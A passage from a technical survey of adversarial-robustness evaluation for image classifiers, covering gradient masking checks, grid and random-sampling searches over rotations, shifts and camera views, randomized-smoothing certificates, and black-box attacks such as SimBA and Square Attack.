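On the undefended network, PGD with 10 or 20 restarts found every vulnerable input that any other method found. Without this control, the gaps in the second table could come from a badly tuned PGD. With the defence, PGD with 20 restarts found only 83% of the known vulnerable inputs at K = 6, while the grid found all of them. PGD was searching a space that contained the adversarial examples it missed, but the gradients did not lead it to them, which is gradient masking.

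The effect is clearer in some rows than in others. PGD with 20 restarts did better than the grid at K = 2 and about as well at K = 1. The evidence for masking comes mainly from the larger subspaces and from the contrast with the undefended network.

The gain from restarts also suggests masking. One run of PGD found about 63% of the vulnerable inputs on average over the six subspaces, and 20 runs found 91%. When *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested the same defence with 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated widely without reliably improving, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. Under those conditions each restart is mostly another random draw, so more restarts find more vulnerable inputs.

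That evaluation also showed that the defence gave almost no protection. The attack estimated the average slope of the loss around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smooths out the jumps, and followed this slope for 100 steps. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of the basic defended network to 0%, from the 13.1% its designers had reported. The accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

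The shares in the tables don't account for inputs that all the methods missed. If a subspace contained adversarial examples for 100 images and the methods together found them for only 40, the grid would score 1.00 by finding those 40. The shares also don't measure how many inputs were vulnerable, so they can't be compared between the two networks as success rates.

The shares may also come from few inputs. Lucas and colleagues don't state how many they tested, but the 0.96 and 0.87 in the undefended row for K = 2 would fit 22 and 20 inputs out of 23. A single input could then move a share by four points. They also don't explain why the grid beat the random samples so clearly on the defended network at K = 6, even though they had added the samples to make up for the grid's gaps. They don't say how the random points were spread over the ball.

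### Spacing, cell size and cost

Lucas and colleagues cut B from 1,001 to 9 as K rose, because the number of grid points would otherwise have exploded. The price is a coarser grid. If the points on each axis run from −ε to ε, the spacing is

s = 2ε / (B − 1)

and the largest gap is at the centre of a grid cell, which lies half a diagonal, or (s/2)√K, from the nearest points. A round adversarial region with a smaller radius than that can sit in the middle of a cell without touching any of them.

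| K | B | Full grid, B^K | Points inside the L2 ball | Spacing | Half-diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 51 | 2,601 | 1,961 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 21 | 9,261 | 4,169 | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 11 | 14,641 | 3,121 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 9 | 59,049 | 5,913 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 9 | 531,441 | 23,793 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

At K = 6, a region with a radius of 0.15, almost a third of the budget, can lie entirely between the points. The search can therefore fairly be called exhaustive at K = 1 but not at K = 6. To keep the spacing of 0.001 in six dimensions, the evaluator would need 1,001^6 points, or about 10^18, which would take around 30,000 years at a million queries per second. Leaving out the points outside the ball would cut this by about nine tenths, but the search would still take thousands of years.

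Only about 4% of the six-dimensional grid's 531,441 points lie inside the ball, so a sweep under an L2 budget needs far fewer than B^K trials, but it also covers less than the full grid would.

Random sampling runs into the same limit. A round region of radius ρ inside the six-dimensional ball fills (ρ/0.5)^6 of its volume. By the rule for random sampling, a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3 · (0.5/ρ)^6 queries, which is 47,000 for a radius of 0.1 and 3 million for a radius of 0.05. Halving the radius multiplies the queries by 64, as it does for a grid. A grid that is certain to hit every region of radius 0.05 needs around 20 million points inside the ball. That is roughly six or seven times as many queries as random sampling needs for a 95% chance, and few evaluators would have a reason to run them.

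These figures are for isolated pockets of error. An undefended network instead has a nearly flat decision boundary, which cuts a cap off the ball. The grid misses this cap only if the cap is thin, which may be why the grid failed on no more than a few inputs in the first table.

The small effective budget also limits the search, and a finer grid does not increase it. For six random dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the rule of Godfrey and colleagues gives an effective budget of about 0.022.

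Random sampling works better against a nearly linear network when it covers the whole image instead of a small subspace. A six-dimensional subspace typically captures a fraction of about 0.044 of the gradient's length. About one random direction in 140 has a cosine with the gradient at least that large, so a couple of hundred random changes of full length do as well as a perfect search of the subspace. The best of half a million changes moves almost twice as far along the gradient. Confining the search to a few dimensions weakens the attack but makes it more useful as a test, because all the methods then search the same small space, and anything that PGD misses is easier to see.

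### Random sampling as a routine check

Before Grid-sweep, evaluators looked for gradient masking by brute force, but they searched the full input space. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

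They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some inputs.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

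Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the random-sampling sign into a procedure. The evaluator takes about a hundred inputs and draws a few hundred thousand random points for each, starting at a large distance from the original. Whenever a point is misclassified, the search continues only at smaller distances. At 300,000 points per input, this takes 30 million queries, which is manageable for someone running the model on their own machines. The paper's checklist sets a lower minimum of 10,000 noise draws per example. It also recommends comparing attacks example by example, since an average can hide a few inputs on which only the weaker attack succeeded.

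If random sampling succeeds where PGD failed, PGD was not working properly, but if sampling also fails, the evaluator learns little about an attacker who searches on purpose. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. The 3/N bound on errors in random noise likewise tells the evaluator little about a deliberate search.

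On a roughly linear network, the random-sampling check detects gradient masking only when it is severe. The best of 100,000 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image has a cosine of about 0.08 with the gradient, so the samples succeed only when the budget is about 13 times the length of the shortest adversarial change. A gradient attack only a fifth as effective as it should be would still easily beat them. The check works much better on models like k-Winners-Take-All, whose output changes abruptly and whose errors are scattered through the ball.

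Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022) report one of the few tests with numbers in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*. Their defence removes part of each face image before a recognition model compares it with another. The attacker tries to make two photographs of the same person look like different people to the model. Ren and colleagues limited the perturbation to 1% of the image's vector length and set a strict criterion for success, so that PGD would fail on most pairs and random sampling would have room to do better. PGD succeeded on 3.10% of the pairs, and 100,000 random samples per pair succeeded on 0.27%.

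The benchmark has 3,000 matching pairs, so these shares come to about 93 pairs for PGD and eight for random sampling. PGD also succeeded on all eight of those pairs, which the model already scored at or near the threshold without any attack.

Random sampling did worse than PGD, as it should against a defence that doesn't mask gradients, but the test was weak. The defence works on grey images of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the best of 100,000 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the gradient, so it has about a twenty-fifth of the effect of a well-aimed change of the same size. Sampling would have done worse than PGD even if the gradients had been badly distorted, as long as they still pointed roughly the right way.

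### Current practice

No later evaluation seems to have used Subspace Grid-sweep by name. Papers still include the random-sampling check in their checklists, sometimes without doing any sampling, as in two 2025 papers on spiking neural networks. The units of these networks send on-or-off pulses, so they have no useful gradient, and attackers have to substitute a smooth approximation. This makes gradient masking a serious possibility.

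Two papers claim to pass the random-sampling test without reporting any random samples. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, argue that their network could fail the test only if gradient-based attacks found no adversarial examples. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) counts its defence as passing because single-step and iterative gradient attacks still fool it.

The argument fails because gradient attacks can succeed on many inputs and still miss others that random points would find. On k-Winners-Take-All, a single run of PGD found about 63% of the known vulnerable inputs, so it would have met both papers' criteria while missing more than a third. Sampling is informative only on inputs where the gradient attack fails. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the network still classified 20.55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after a seven-step PGD attack, and those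 were the images to sample around.

Evaluators who test a model without its gradients now mostly use a search guided by the scores, which finds the same errors with far fewer queries than exhaustive trials. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested a classifier with 86.81% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell to 81.81% under Square Attack, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and to 76.63% under a gradient-based version of the standard attack suite AutoAttack, adapted to randomised models. The paper takes the larger drop under the gradient-based attack as a sign that the gradients are informative.

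Square Attack might have come second to AutoAttack even if the gradients had been partly masked, because the classifier is randomised. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. The two averages also don't show whether Square Attack broke any images that AutoAttack missed.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from score differences in random directions, with 16 or 32 samples per estimate. SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of the models, as expected, but even with so few samples it exposed gradient masking in one type, the Laplace RFC. It may still miss other faults, because the points it compared were at most 0.001 apart, and masking can make the scores uninformative over such short distances.

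Other evaluators check the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope predicted by the gradient with the measured change in the loss along ten random directions per image, using steps between 0.0001 and 0.01. The mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, which *DRIFT* considers small. But the gradients had a median length of 1.67, so in a 224-by-224 colour image the typical slope along a random direction is only 1.67/388, or about 0.004. If the mismatch is an absolute difference, it is about as large as the slopes being checked. Even a perfect match would show only that the gradient is right very close to the image, and on k-Winners-Take-All the problems with the gradient start at the edge of each plateau.

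The checks that need the least computation come from the remaining warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) ran PGD with 1 to 200 steps and budgets from 2/255 to 64/255, and confirmed that accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found exceptions to this pattern in classifiers trained on voting data. A stronger gradient attack did not always do more damage to one network, and the gradients of two others were exactly zero. The classifiers were often so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded their two probabilities to exactly 1 and 0.

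Rounding like this also defeats a search guided by the output probabilities, which stay at 1 and 0 until the label changes. Grids and random samples are unaffected because they use only the label. An evaluator with access to the model can do better by reading the logits or changing the loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* recovered useful gradients with a modified loss function.

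## Exhaustive trials: rotating and shifting the image

A random subspace small enough to search exhaustively usually contains very little of the model's gradient. An attacker can avoid this problem by rotating and shifting the image. This search has only three dimensions (the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), so the attacker can try every point on a grid, yet even a small rotation changes much of the image.

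### A grid of 775 transformations

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for 299-by-299 ImageNet images. Their grid had 31 angles, 2° apart, and five positions along each shift axis, for 775 combinations. They filled the uncovered parts of the frame with black.

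They ran two other attacks over the same range. In worst-of-k sampling, with k set to 10, the attacker draws k transformations at random and succeeds if the model errs on any of them. The gradient attack started from a random transformation and took 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
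| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random queries lowered accuracy 81% as much as the 775-point grid did on CIFAR-10, 63% as much on ImageNet, and 35% as much on MNIST.

Images differ greatly in how easily a transformation fools the model. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of an error under a random transformation, the model would classify fewer than 1% correctly on all ten draws, but it did so for 20%. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points that fooled the model for each image. Most images had only a few, but for a significant fraction at least 20% of the points worked. Ten random draws have an 89% chance of fooling the model on an image where 20% of transformations work, and about a 1% chance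 where only one in 775 does.

Combining rotation and shifting matters more than searching either one finely. On CIFAR-10, trying all 31 rotations without shifting the image reduced accuracy to 24.7%, and trying all 25 shifts without rotating it reduced accuracy to 66.2%. Ten random combinations of the two reduced accuracy further than either search, with fewer queries.

Turning and shifting can push part of the object out of the frame, but this did not cause the losses. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible and trained new networks on the bordered images. The grid still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Training against small L-infinity changes did not help either. An MNIST network trained that way kept only 1.2% accuracy under the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network.

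Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues reached 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet by drawing ten transformations of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower.

A coarse test makes such defences look stronger than they are. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with random transformations, accuracy was 79.9% under the worst of ten draws and 58.9% under the grid. The ten draws caused a third of the accuracy loss that the grid caused, compared with 81% on the undefended network. Training had removed many of the errors, and the remaining ones were harder to find by chance.

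### Why the gradient attack loses

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack reduced accuracy about as much as one random transformation, so its 200 steps barely improved on its random starting point. On MNIST the steps helped, but the attack was still much weaker than the grid search.

To see why gradient attacks often fail here, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images. The surface had many local peaks, most of them too low to cause an error, and an attack that climbs the gradient stops at the nearest one. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. In attacks on individual pixels, the peaks tend to be about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the attacker reaches.

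They suggest that the low dimension is part of the difficulty. There is usually some direction that still raises the loss when an attack can adjust thousands of pixels, but there may be none when it can adjust only three numbers. The gradients are also accurate here, unlike those of a k-Winners-Take-All network, but they give the effect of a tiny rotation, and the rotations that cause errors may be several degrees away.

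The angles that fool a model do not form a single interval. A network may be wrong at 8° and 20° but right at 14°. An attacker therefore can't rely on testing only the ends of the range, or on repeatedly halving it, to find the errors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient attack, which as described had only one random start per image, while the random search had ten draws. Restarts would probably have narrowed the gap, as they did for PGD in the subspace tests by Lucas and colleagues. But each start took 200 gradient computations, so four starts would have taken more computation than the whole grid.

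Using the scores to choose the next angle also helps little in such a small search space. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with rotations of up to 30°. One of their attacks started at a random angle, compared the losses 6° to either side, moved to the angle with the higher loss, and repeated this ten times. With ten starts, or about 200 queries, it reduced accuracy to 39.6%. Trying a hundred independent random angles reduced accuracy to 40.0% with half the queries.

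Large rotations are more likely to cause errors, so Li and colleagues also drew angles mostly from near the ends of the range. This helped more when the attack used few queries. For an undefended MNIST network and rotations of up to 50°, ten angles drawn this way reduced accuracy to 15.4%, compared with 27.2% for ten drawn uniformly.

### How fine the grid must be

The step size needed in a search over rotation angles depends on the size of the image. When an image rotates by a small angle, a pixel at distance r from the centre moves by r times the angle in radians. The corner of a 224×224-pixel image is 158 pixels from the centre, so each 2° step (0.035 radians) moves it by 5.5 pixels.

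| Image width | Distance to corner | Corner movement per 2° step | Angles for half-pixel steps over 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 22.6 | 0.8 | about 50 |
| 224 pixels | 158 | 5.5 | about 330 |
| 299 pixels | 211 | 7.4 | about 440 |

Half a pixel is a sensible target because rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so the image usually changes little over that distance. Corner pixels move the most, but the object is usually nearer the middle. In a 224-pixel image, a pixel halfway between the centre and the nearest edge moves about 2 pixels per 2° step.

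The 31 angles used by Engstrom and colleagues were therefore fairly fine for CIFAR-10 but coarse for ImageNet. The shifts were coarser still. They tried five positions along each axis, which are 1.5 pixels apart for CIFAR-10, where the range was 3 pixels either way, but 12 pixels apart for ImageNet, where it was 24. An ImageNet shift can therefore be 6 pixels from the nearest grid point along both axes.

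A grid with half-pixel steps for both the angle and the shifts would have 13 × 13 × 50, or about 8,500, points for CIFAR-10. For a 299-pixel image it would have 97 × 97 × 440, or about 4 million, more than 5,000 times as many as the grid they used. A full grid over the angle and two shifts is therefore practical for small images. For large ones, it is close to the limit of what an evaluator can run and takes far more queries than most attackers can make.

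The ImageNet accuracy of 31.4% is thus an upper limit on accuracy under the worst transformation, and a finer grid would probably lower it. When Li and colleagues tried random angles on 500 ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 47.8% with 10 angles to 44.4% with 20, 41.4% with 50 and 40.0% with 100. Each additional angle produced fewer new errors, but the number of errors was still rising at 100 angles, which were 0.6° apart on average.

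### Certifying the angles between the samples

A grid search cannot try every rotation angle, because angle is continuous, so the evaluator needs a separate argument about what happens between the sampled angles. By contrast, there are exactly 1,257 whole-pixel shifts over a distance of at most 20 pixels, and an evaluator who tests all of them has proved the result for that image.

Li and colleagues supply one with randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the correct label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, then no change with an L2 length below

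R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 0.12. A rotation of 30° changes the image by far more than that, but a rotation of a few hundredths of a degree may not. The certificate is built from many such short distances:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the image to each.
2. Estimate p_A and p_B at each angle from noisy copies, and calculate the smallest R.
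3. Find an upper limit on the L2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the image at the nearest sampled angle.
4. If this limit is below R, the label is the same at every angle in the range.

Step 3 uses no model queries, because it only compares rotated copies of the picture. Li and colleagues measure the distances at n further angles between each pair of samples, then add an allowance for the remaining gaps, equal to the size of the gap times the fastest rate at which the squared distance can change. Each pixel's contribution to that rate is proportional to its distance from the centre, because pixels farther out move further in a rotation. They avoid sudden changes at the edges by blacking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture.

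They tested different spacings on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10° and brightness changes of up to 10%. The table shows the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified.

| Sampled angles N | Further angles n per gap | Average limit on the distance | Certified, σ = 0.05 | Certified, σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 60.4% |
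| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

With 556 angles over a range of 20°, neighbouring samples are 0.036° apart, and the outermost visible pixel moves about a hundredth of a pixel between them. That is about a fiftieth of a half-pixel step. With a tenth as many angles, most of the certificates disappeared, although the classifier was no less accurate. The spacing has to be this fine because R covers every possible change of a given length, including changes that no rotation could produce.

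More noise makes R larger, which permits a coarser grid, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74.4% for the undefended network to 46.2%, and they could certify 30.4% of pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell less, from 88.6% to 82.6%, and they could certify 63.6%.

The certificate also takes many queries. Li and colleagues allow up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, or 5.6 million for 556 angles, though they stop early once an angle has clearly passed or failed. Certifying the 30° range took an average of 141 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 39 minutes per ImageNet image on a machine with a single graphics processor. At that speed, their 500 ImageNet test images would take about two weeks. *Randomized smoothing* for images still usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands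 of noisy samples, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

Under the attacks that Li and colleagues ran on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was hardly more accurate than the undefended one (37.8% versus 37.0%), but it was guaranteed to withstand any rotation in the range for 30.4% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier was 69.2% accurate under attack and the undefended one 21.4%. These guarantees don't cover a rotation combined with a shift, which did the most damage in the grid search. Covering that combination in the same way would require samples along two more axes.

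### Moving the camera and the lights

Rotating a flat image is a simple version of moving a camera around an object. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched over camera parameters in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models in 11 categories and trained networks to recognise them. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for which way is up, and one for its field of view. Another 11 describe each light.

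A fine grid over ten numbers is too large to search, since a spacing of 2% of the range needs 51 points per axis, or about 10^17 combinations. Madan and colleagues instead used a gradient-free method called CMA-Search. Starting from a correctly classified view, it draws a group of nearby camera settings from a normal distribution, renders each and queries the network. If none causes an error, it keeps the settings with the lowest probability for the correct class and uses them to update the centre and shape of the distribution. The update depends only on the ranking of these probabilities. The search stops after 15 rounds.

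The search found camera changes that caused errors on 71% of the starting images for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. The average change was 1.83% of the camera parameters' range. Lighting changes caused errors on 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.5%. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, were more vulnerable to camera changes, with errors on about 85% of the images. A network designed to give the same answer when the image shifts sideways still failed on 53%.

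Before the attack, ResNet18 recognised only 75% of new views of the objects it had trained on, and one of the transformers only 58%. Many of the correctly classified views were therefore probably close to an error already. Each success rate also comes from only 20 starting images, repeated ten times. Madan and colleagues did not compare CMA-Search with the same number of random camera settings near the starting view, so the results don't show how much the scores contributed.

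Madan and colleagues plotted the misclassified views by camera position and orientation and found no clear pattern. The errors were spread across the whole space, whereas human mistakes are concentrated at unusual angles. An evaluator therefore can't save queries by testing only unusual viewpoints. A grid with ten points per axis would also miss many of the errors, since they were on average less than 2% of the range away from a correctly classified view.

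Like Engstrom and colleagues, Madan and colleagues had trouble finding errors with gradients. They used gradient descent through the renderer, and they attribute the difficulty to the small number of dimensions. In an earlier experiment on artificial data, which they cite, PGD worked only above about 60 dimensions. CMA-Search worked with as few as three, but its results vary between runs, so a single failed search is weak evidence that a network is safe. On one network that had seemed robust, ten repeats gave an average success rate of 14%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

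They also applied the search to ordinary ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates slightly different views of a scene from a single picture. The search found small camera movements that fooled ResNet18 and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They show examples but report no success rate.

### Quarter turns and half turns

Tests on newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images, mostly use much larger rotations of 90°, 180° or 270°. These rotations rearrange the pixels of a square image without blending them. With no angles in between to test, four queries cover the whole set, including the unrotated image.

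In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models 350 photographs, each rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asked for the angle. Nearly every model recognised upright pictures, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognised more than 70% of upside-down ones. None of the models, including GPT-5, could reliably tell a 90° turn from a 270° turn, though people did so with over 97% accuracy.

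GPT-4o correctly identified 69% of the 90° rotations and 19% of the 270° rotations. If a model recognized every sideways image but guessed its direction, the two rates would add up to 100%, however strongly it favored one answer. GPT-4o's rates add up to 88%, so it may have been unable to tell the two directions apart. Further training on other images improved recognition of upside-down images, but for sideways images, any gain at 90° came with a loss at 270°.

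Running the model on several rotated copies of an image and taking a majority vote improved the weaker models. Engstrom and colleagues had used a similar vote among randomly transformed copies as a defence. Combined with worst-of-10 training, it raised accuracy under their grid-search attack to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Both methods require several model calls for each answer.

Niu and colleagues did not measure adversarial examples in the sense used for classifiers, because a model that can't name an image's orientation may still recognise the object. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) doesn't measure them either. It tests whether models can predict what an image will show after a half turn, using pictures whose meaning may change when they are upside down. The models did poorly, and when they had to pick the correctly rotated picture from four candidates, they scored near or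 below the 25% expected from guessing. To measure the kind of failure found with the 775-point grid, an evaluator would have to ask these models to name the object at many small angles and shifts, with one call for each.

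## Controlled comparisons: random search guided by the scores

An attacker who changes individual pixels has thousands of numbers to set instead of three, and needs the scores to keep the number of queries manageable. The two best-known random searches of this kind are SimBA and Square Attack, both from 2019. They differ mainly in the size and shape of the changes the attacker proposes.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

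SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is the method of Guo and colleagues. The attacker chooses a set of orthonormal directions and a step size s, and then follows this procedure:

1. Query the original picture and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Draw a direction q at random from the set, without putting it back.
3. Add s·q to the picture and query it. If the probability of the correct class has fallen, keep the change and return to step 2.
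4. Otherwise subtract s·q instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability has fallen, and discard the direction if it has not.
5. Stop as soon as another class is the most probable.

In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, so a kept step raises or lowers that value by s. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

After T steps of size s, the perturbation has length at most s√T. With s = 0.2, this limit is 2 after 100 steps and 4 after 400. If each step lowers the score by an amount proportional to s, the total fall is proportional to sT, which is s√T times √T. An attacker who wants the same fall from a perturbation half as long therefore has to take four times as many steps, each a quarter of the size.

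In a locally linear model, either the step or its opposite always lowers the probability. Guo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. One of the two steps lowered the probability for only 73% of single-pixel directions, compared with 98% of smooth, low-frequency patterns. The remaining 27% of single-pixel directions each used two queries without lowering it.

SimBA never reuses a direction. This prevents steps from cancelling each other, but the attacker cannot undo a step that later turns out to be a mistake. The method also tracks only the correct class, so it is vulnerable to class drift.

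### Square Attack: moving between corners

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changes many pixels at once and uses the margin loss. With an L-infinity budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by ε at random, and query the result.
2. Pick a square window at a random position, with a side length h taken from a fixed schedule.
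3. Draw a random sign for each colour channel, and set all of that channel's values in the window to the original value plus ε or minus ε. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
4. Query the new picture. Keep it if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous picture.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

The published algorithm adds 2ε or −2ε to the window and then clips the result to the budget, which has the same effect. A value already at +ε stays there when the attacker adds 2ε and moves to −ε when the attacker subtracts it. Every value therefore differs from the original by exactly ε, unless the limit of 0 or 1 is closer, which puts the image at a corner of the L-infinity box.

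Searching only the corners makes sense because, in a linear model, the best L-infinity change moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its gradient, which is a corner. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful attacks on real networks usually end at corners too. The attacker then only has to decide whether each value goes up or down, so two grid points per axis are enough. A finer grid would take more queries and, on a nearly linear network, gain nothing. The attacker instead has to refine the size of the squares.

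The schedule sets the share of pixels that each window covers, which starts at 5% on ImageNet. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and the attacker rescales these points for other budgets. In a 224-by-224 image, the side of the square window is 50 pixels at first, 25 after 50 queries, 13 after 1,000 and 3 at the end. The starting share is the only setting the attacker has to choose, and it matters little. On ResNet-50, the average number of queries stayed below 140 for every starting share from 1.25% to 40%.

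Under an L2 budget, the attacker can't choose changes in different places independently, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest. The L2 version of the attack picks two windows, erases the change in one, and uses the freed length to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign in the other. The total change always has length ε before the attacker clips values to between 0 and 1.

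### What the convergence proof assumes

Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a random search of this kind converges, under assumptions about both the loss and the proposals. The loss g must be smooth, so that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The random proposals δ must average to zero, and for a step size γ and constants C and C̃ they must satisfy

E‖δ‖² ≤ γ²C and E|δ · v| ≥ C̃γ‖v‖ for every direction v

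where E is the average over the random draws. The condition on v means that, wherever the gradient points, a typical proposal has some component along it. With T steps of size γ/√T, the smallest average gradient length that the search reaches is then at most

(2 / (γC̃√T)) · [g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2]

The proof compares the gain from the slope with the effect of curvature. The attacker keeps only proposals that lower the loss, so the average gain from the slope is half the average size of δ · ∇g. Curvature can reduce this gain by at most L‖δ‖²/2, which shrinks faster than the gain as the steps get smaller. The bound is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

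Square Attack's proposals violate the condition on v. Suppose the gradient is a checkerboard of +1 and −1. A square with an even side covers equally many of each, so a change with a single sign per channel has zero inner product with the gradient, and C̃ would have to be zero. The published counterexample uses a 2-by-2 window and the pattern (−1)^(kl) for row k and column l. This seems to be a misprint, because that pattern does not sum to zero over the window, while the checkerboard (−1)^(k+l) does.

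The condition does hold for a variant that draws a separate sign for every value in the window. But on ResNet-50 this variant needed 153 queries on average, compared with 73 for the version with one sign per channel.

Square Attack uses one sign across each window because neighbouring pixels in image classifiers tend to push the score in the same direction. In a window of 50 by 50 pixels where all gradient entries are equal, a change with one sign adds up all 2,500 entries, while independent random signs mostly cancel and leave the equivalent of about 40. Using one sign makes the attack faster on common gradients, but it loses the guarantee for unusual ones, such as checkerboards.

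Even for the variant, the theorem provides little evidence about whether the attack will succeed. It covers a search without a perturbation budget, whereas the attacker has to stay inside the box. It guarantees only a point where the gradient is small, which need not be an adversarial example. It also requires steps that shrink as the number of queries grows, while Square Attack always flips values by the full 2ε and shrinks only the area.

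The square shape has a separate justification. A convolutional network starts by sliding small filters over the picture, and a changed region has its full effect on a filter only where the filter fits entirely inside it. Among regions of 36 pixels, a 3-by-3 filter fits into a 6-by-6 square in 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14, and a 3-by-12 rectangle in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square is the best shape for any square filter at least two pixels wide.

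### Rivals that estimate the gradient

**ZOO** (zeroth-order optimisation, 2017) estimates the gradient directly by nudging one input value at a time, using two queries per value. The attacker updates the image after each small batch of values instead of waiting for a complete gradient.

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the gradient with **natural evolution strategies (NES)**. In a linear model, an estimate from 50 random directions on a 299-by-299 colour image has a cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient. The attacker takes one step along this poor estimate, then makes a new one from scratch.

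**Bandits** (2019) reuses its gradient estimate from one step to the next, because the gradient changes little between steps. At each step, the attacker tries adding a random change to the estimate and subtracting it, then shifts the estimate towards the version that better matches the slope. The method also assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, which leaves fewer values to estimate.

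**SignHunter** (2020) estimates only the sign of each gradient entry. It starts with a guess for every sign and flips the whole set, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values, keeping every flip that improves the loss. A full pass takes about 2D queries. Like Square Attack, it moves between corners of the L-infinity box, but its blocks have fixed positions, while Square Attack's windows can lie anywhere and overlap.

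### The original comparisons

Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against ResNet-50 on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. SimBA could try up to 10,000 directions per image.

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean L2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best label-only attack | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, single pixels | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |

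SimBA's median was 944 queries, well below its mean, because a few difficult images took many thousands of queries. In targeted attacks it needed 7,899 queries on average, compared with 20,614 for NES. On CIFAR-10 it needed 322 queries, with a success rate of 100%.

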